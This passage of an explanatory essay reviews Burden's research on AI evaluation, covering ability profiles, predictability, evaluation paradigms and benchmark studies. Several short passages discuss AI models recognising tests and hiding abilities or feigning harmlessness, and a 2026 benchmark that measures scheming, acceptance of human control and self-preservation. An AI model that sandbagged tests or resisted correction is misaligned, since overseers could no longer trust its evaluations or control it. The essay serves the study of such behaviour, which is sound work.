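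The numerical errors depended on whether the layout contained the right features. For object permanence, on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.28 for all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 that Team A had built only from features in the layout. The paper calls the errors modest, but answering 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29 if the true values were spread evenly over the scale. One agent understood hidden objects only in tests with cups. The layout had no feature for the type of test, so Team B concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms, which appeared in all the other object permanence tests.

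Rinesi, an outside reader, pointed out that the method isn't purely data-driven, because the evaluator has to supply a theory of what the tasks demand. Burden and his colleagues say their biggest challenge is the need for detailed knowledge of the subject and well-designed tests.

### General scales for language models

Experts can describe 69 tasks in a simple arena by hand, but not the thousands of questions people put to language models. Zhou and colleagues wanted profiles like those from measurement layouts without the manual work. Burden was the sixteenth listed author, so the method is the team's rather than his own, though it draws on his work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* says Cambridge led the study, while Microsoft presents it as the work of its own researchers with Princeton and Valencia. The figures below come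 from the March 2025 preprint, not the *Nature* version.

The team wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating a question from 0 to 5+ on one kind of demand. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can meet a demand at level 2, and one in 10,000 at level 5. The team based these figures on education statistics rather than on giving the questions to thousands of people. They also gave each question a separate score for how hard its answer is to guess.

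GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The team ran 15 language models on the questions and drew 18 characteristic curves for each model. For the natural science curve, for example, they used a question at level 3 only if none of its other demands was higher than 3. A model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

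That ability score is meant to stay the same when the test changes. Llama got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If someone repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times in the test, its score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level would not change, and neither would its ability. This method has no direct counterpart to the 2020 definition of generality, but the shape of the 18-part profile shows a model's breadth.

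The profiles showed that larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. The reasoning models also seemed better at modelling people's minds, but only about 300 questions tested that.

To predict whether a language model would answer each question correctly, the team trained a simple statistical model for each language model, using only the question's demand levels and how guessable it was. They compared these statistical models with a fine-tuned language model that was given the question's text and with a method based on word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words). The table shows how often each predictor would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the averages give more weight to stronger models.

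| Questions being predicted | Demand levels | Fine-tuned model | Word embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the rubrics only matched the fine-tuned model, though training took four seconds instead of 300 hours. They did better than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar tasks, which are the harder and more useful case. Their predicted probabilities also stayed close to the real success rates, with an average gap of 0.037 on new benchmarks, against 0.121 for the fine-tuned model. The predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, the ranking figure fell from 0.853 to 0.710.

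These results support the rubrics more than they support the ability profiles, because the main predictor learns directly from each model's successes and failures and doesn't use the 18 abilities. Estimates of high ability are also partly guesswork, because there were few very hard questions. The team therefore anchored each curve with an artificial point, zero success at level 20, which carries half the weight in the fit. Any ability score above 5 depends heavily on that choice. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+, which newer models will need.

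Automated annotation is another possible weak point. Five of the authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three rating each question, and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But all five had worked on the project, and some questions were beyond their expertise. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its results were the easiest to predict. That may be a coincidence, or its ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o.

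The rubrics cover only text, and measure what a system can do, not what it tends to do. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the study's secondary authors looks forward to extending them to propensities, which could help in testing whether models are aligned or under control. Other researchers have applied item response theory to safety more directly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an analysis of how 192 language models answered more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. The method could predict a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions and detect when a model had changed without notice. Its difficulty estimates depend on how those 192 models answered, so they could shift as new models join the pool. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to avoid this dependence.

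## What does he think is wrong with AI evaluation, and what should replace it?

Burden's main complaint is that AI evaluation reports how a system did on a test, when the people using the result need to know how it will behave in other situations. He wants evaluators to measure the underlying abilities and tendencies that would help them predict that. He sets out this view most fully in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), which he wrote alone. His co-authored papers add more specific proposals.

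### Why he works on existential risk

In his 2020 interview with CSER, Burden gave a moral reason for worrying about existential risk. He thinks humans are responsible for increasing wellbeing and reducing suffering, in nature as well as in society, because they pass knowledge from one generation to the next, which lets them build societies. They can't meet that responsibility if they go extinct or permanently lose their potential. His complaint that measures of intelligence were "overtly biocentric" reflects the same worry.

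He was pessimistic about cooperation. He described societies as layers of prisoners' dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly although everyone would do better by cooperating. He blamed this, along with governments' inability to plan far ahead, for weak responses to climate change and AGI. His Future of Life Institute profile is more balanced and mentions immense possible benefits from AI alongside "an unprecedented level of risk". He doesn't estimate in either place how likely a catastrophe is or describe how one would happen.

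The 2024 paper connects this concern to evaluation. Someone has to check whether developers' efforts to make a system safe have succeeded, so Burden considers good evaluation necessary for safety, though not sufficient.

### What a test score leaves out

Burden argues that evaluators can't test everything a general-purpose system might be asked to do, so their results have to support predictions about cases they didn't test. Users can combine the system's tasks in any way they like (his example is solving an equation through Latin poetry). The number of tests needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks vary, much as the number of situations did for his agents at York.

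Burden thinks average scores are bad at predicting when an AI system will succeed or fail. He imagines a version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. Its overall win rate would not show this, and anyone who assumed that amateurs are easier to beat than champions would predict the wrong results.

He chose HELM, a large benchmark for language models, as his case study because he considers it one of the better ones. It covers more than 30 models, and its creators publish the individual results. But its test of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) uses only English film reviews, and both of its summarisation tests use news articles. Burden describes a hypothetical program that recognises the film, looks up its average rating online and scores well without understanding the review. HELM's creators partly guard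 against this by adding slightly edited reviews whose verdict is reversed. His general point is about construct validity, or whether a test measures what its designers say it measures.

Competition makes this worse, because researchers gain prestige from topping a leaderboard and so optimise for the score. Burden borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "chmess", a game that differs from chess in a few rules. He says much of AI development is building excellent chmess players and then claiming that they can play chess. He still wants evaluation to use numbers, and he accepts that benchmarks help to compare models and track progress.

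### His objections to "evals"

Safety researchers often shorten "evaluations" to "evals", but Burden argues that the shorter word has come to mean something narrower, a search for faults in existing models. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. Developers then try to train that behaviour away.

He objects to the focus on "dangerous capabilities" because it confuses an ability with its use. The skills needed to write malware also help people defend against it, and most humans could do serious harm but don't. He would rather find the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour. He adds that lacking a useful ability can also be dangerous, as with a medical system that treats some groups of patients worse than others.

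This objection is only partly convincing. A model doesn't need a harmful motive of its own if a malicious user has one, and if the model can't help someone make a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it would be willing to. Tests of dangerous capabilities can therefore rule out some harms, provided the testers try hard enough to bring out the ability.

Burden argues more convincingly that a red team's failure to find problems doesn't show that there are none. Retraining also changes the model in ways nobody can fully predict, so developers have to test it again. He calls this an endless game of whack-a-mole. Some policy proposals would let companies deploy large models once they pass safety evaluations, and he worries that these evaluations may set a lower bar than a full assessment would.

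### Tests made for other minds

Burden's alternative draws on the cognitive sciences, which have spent over a century testing minds they can't observe directly. Psychometrics offers methods, such as item response theory, for inferring hidden abilities from patterns of success. Animal psychology offers careful controls and Morgan's canon, the rule that researchers shouldn't credit an animal with a higher ability until they have ruled out simpler explanations. He also considers structural equation models, which link test results to hidden causes, but thinks they would be hard to apply to AI because they usually assume linear relationships and a consistent population of subjects.

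Burden acknowledges that a test made for humans or animals may measure something else in a machine. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle in which people complete a pattern of symbols, is a good test of how well humans reason about new problems. But in the 1990s, computer programs that could do little else were beating most people at it, with a lot of help from their designers. In another example, researchers tested whether newborn chicks know that hidden objects still exist by letting them become attached to a plastic cylinder, which the chicks then followed. An AI system has no such instinct, so the experiment won't work without a substitute.

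Burden proposes starting from what a task demands and building the test around that, as he and his colleagues did with measurement layouts. This only partly solves the problem. In their blind test, the method missed invented agents that passed by using tricks.

An IQ score compares a person with other people, but AI systems change constantly and don't form one stable population to compare them against. Burden therefore wants evaluators to measure systems against fixed standards, which requires a better understanding of the ability being tested.

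Two more obstacles grow as systems improve. People may be unable to mark a system's answers if it is better than all of them at the task. A system may also recognise a test and hide an ability or pretend to be harmless. Burden finds it hard to imagine a purely behavioural test that a truly advanced system couldn't defeat in this way. This seriously limits his own programme, because an estimate of ability means little if the system isn't trying.

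He therefore also recommends research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a neural network. It might reveal an intention that a system's behaviour doesn't show, though in 2024 explaining even very small networks took great effort. His other technical recommendation is to build more tests of specific abilities and extend them to predict dangerous behaviour as well as success.

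### Who should act on the results

Better tests don't help if companies ignore the results. Burden points out that OpenAI described dangerous behaviour in its own documentation for GPT-4, and asks why the company released the model. He wants developers of sufficiently capable, large or safety-critical systems to commit to following the recommendations of an independent evaluation. He thinks only international regulation could make this binding.

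He had already supported a related proposal as eighth author of *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The workshop version, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023), describes a body of AI developers and outside evaluators meant to address a lack of variety among evaluators, poorly allocated effort and "races to the bottom", in which competition drives standards down. That last problem resembles the prisoners' dilemmas discussed in the 2020 interview.

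Including developers would probably make it easier to get access to their models, but it would also give companies a say in how others judge them. Burden's 2024 demand for independence is stricter on this point. Governments have since built something more modest, the AAIMES Network, whose members include evaluation bodies from the EU, France and Singapore. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives advice on reporting results clearly enough for others to understand and trust them.

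### Publish every result

Burden's best-known position on reporting is an objection to publishing only averages, made in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, April 2023). The article cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. It also cites an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet missed some cancers that all six had found.

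The article makes four recommendations:

1. Break results down by the features that affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, and vary the important features systematically.
3. Publish the result for every system on every test question, or "instance".
4. Publish information about each question, including its correct answer and its features.

A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Burnell and colleagues admit that labelling questions is laborious, and that splitting data into small groups can produce patterns by chance. Still, following the third recommendation takes little work compared with asking outsiders to rerun every test, and it lets outsiders look for patterns the original researchers missed.

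Making test questions public conflicts with another of Burden's concerns. Developers may then train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will mean less. Publishing the results of old tests while generating new questions for each evaluation would reduce this problem.

The proposal also depends on companies. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, told the Santa Fe Institute that changing publication practices wouldn't be enough, because so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested regulatory approval, like that for medical products, as a possible next step. The proposal still has supporters. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test questions.

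### Predictability before performance

Detailed results are valuable mainly because they make prediction possible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Burden co-wrote with first author Lexin Zhou and many others, argues that researchers should put predictability ahead of performance. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists a 2026 version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

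The paper describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A does worse as roads get more winding, and car B does worse as fog gets thicker. Cars E and F fail in no obvious pattern. Passengers can avoid winding roads when they use car A, but they don't know which conditions to avoid in car F.

To measure this, the paper fixes a set of possible predictors, limited by a budget for things like data and computing, and finds the best one. For a system that either succeeds (1) or fails (0), the measure can be written as

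unpredictability = lowest achievable average of (predicted chance of success − outcome)²

Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time, completely at random. The best possible prediction is always 0.7, and the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, with an error of zero. So the paper's slogan can't be taken literally, and its formal treatment balances predictability against performance.

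A good predictor lets people use an unreliable system safely within its "validity envelope", the conditions in which they can expect it to work. In one study described in the paper, researchers used versions of GPT-3 to tidy up data. They rejected any question on which a small separate model gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, raising the success rate from 55.2% on all the questions to 69.2% on those that remained.

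The gain was smaller for the Animal-AI competition. Predicting from each entrant's own average gave an error of 0.176 on the scale above, and adding the size, distance and position of the reward reduced it to 0.154.

### Six ways to evaluate AI

Burden's 2024 paper argues for one approach. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes the whole field more neutrally. It sorts more than 125 papers into six "paradigms", groups of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions. Burden shares first authorship with Marko Tešić and Lorenzo Pacchiardi.

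| Paradigm | What evaluators do | Share of papers | A main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tests | 57% | Systems may have trained on the questions |
| Evals | Search for unsafe behaviour, often by red-teaming | 10% | Finding nothing doesn't prove safety |
| Construct-oriented | Infer hidden abilities or traits from results | 12% | Needs expert knowledge and detailed models |
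| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 14% | Narrow findings are hard to combine |
| Real-world impact | Measure effects on people using the system | 3.2% | Slow and difficult to run |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Seek guarantees or limits on behaviour | 7.9% | Needs a deep understanding of the system |

The shares describe only the sample, which the team chose for variety, and a few papers count twice. Even so, the small number of real-world studies is striking, since much of evaluation is supposed to prevent harm to people. Burden and colleagues expected this group to grow as AI took on more valuable work.

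They also found that evaluators applied evals and exploratory methods almost entirely to language models, and TEVV mostly to systems such as self-driving cars. Language models lacked provable guarantees. Few researchers combined paradigms, apart from developers who used both benchmarks and evals. The survey repeats an earlier criticism that evaluators rarely consider moral questions about how a system was made, such as whether people consented to the use of their data.

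### The same game in different stories

In *Framing the Game* (2025), Isaac Robinson of Oxford (primary author) and Burden (senior author) tested whether a model's decisions depend on the story around a problem. They used a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

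A Llama model from Meta turned this game into short stories without stating the points. The stories varied in topic, whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the other party was an ally, an enemy or neutral. The results cover ten topics, with 100 stories for each combination of topic, world and relationship, or 6,000 in all. Robinson and Burden gave each story twice to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the same Llama model, swapping the order of the options.

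GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%, while Llama's rates were 54% and 40%. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about 21st-century global politics but 26% of those about sport. Some of the largest effects did not show up in the averages. GPT-4o cooperated equally often in real and imaginary worlds overall, but with allies in fifth-century politics its rate fell from 98% in real settings to 37% in imaginary ones. Just swapping the options changed 15% of Claude's and Llama's decisions and 21% of GPT-4o's.

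These shifts were partly predictable. A statistical model given only the topic, world, relationship and order of options predicted 70% to 74% of decisions correctly. Always guessing the more common choice would have been right just over half the time for Llama and 59% of the time for GPT-4o.

The study clearly shows that a handful of stories can give a misleading picture of a model, but the stories may not all have contained the same game. In the published example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loans. The one that defects gains a "short-term" advantage, which a reader might reasonably value less than the moderate success of cooperating. Robinson and Burden partly answer this objection by reporting that decisions varied just as much when the models explicitly recognised a prisoner's dilemma. They recommend generating new stories for each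 evaluation, which would also make it harder for models to memorise the test.

### Behaviour under pressure

The 2026 study by Petrova and Burden comes closest to what Burden asked for in place of tests for dangerous capabilities. It gives models scenarios where behaving well has a downside, such as disappointing a user. The scenarios cover honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, accepting human control, and scheming. A hundred people rated a sample of 100 scenarios and gave them an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism.

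Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first among the 24 models, averaging 4.66 out of 5 and passing 90.0% of scenarios. Mistral Large 3 came last, averaging 2.92 and passing 42.8%. Models did best at accepting human control (4.24 on average) and worst at avoiding manipulation (3.52). Robustness was the weakest category for 14 models, including the top three. Scores for protecting privacy ranged from 1.22 to 5.00, so a buyer who cared about privacy would need those scores as well as the overall ranking.

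The general factor that Petrova and Burden found accounted for 60.2% of the variation in behaviour. They suggest that testing a few well-chosen behaviours might replace testing all of them, which would be cheaper. Their approach is hard to reconcile with Burden's 2024 paper. Factor analysis depends on comparing members of a population, and he had argued that AI systems don't form a stable one. The models came from nine companies, and the factor may partly reflect how much effort each company put into safety training. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that similar training across different goals could have produced the factor.

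They also put a lot of weight on self-preservation, the only behaviour that correlated negatively with the general factor. Its loading, which measures how strongly it goes with the factor, was −0.113. With so few models, that is hard to distinguish from no relationship. They interpret it as meaning that better-behaved models are less self-preserving. But a high score on the paper's scale means good behaviour, so unless they reversed the scale for this item, the negative loading is weak evidence that better-behaved models are more self-preserving.

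To check whether the factor simply measured capability, they compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Across 19 models the correlation was 0.72, so capability accounted for about 52% of the variation. Some of the rest may be measurement error.

The index is also a good reason not to read Burden as opposing all single scores. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Separate ability profiles wouldn't show that trend as easily. Small differences on the index are less informative. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but Epoch's published uncertainty ranges for earlier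 leading models were several points wide. A hospital choosing between two models with such close scores would learn more from their errors on its own cases.
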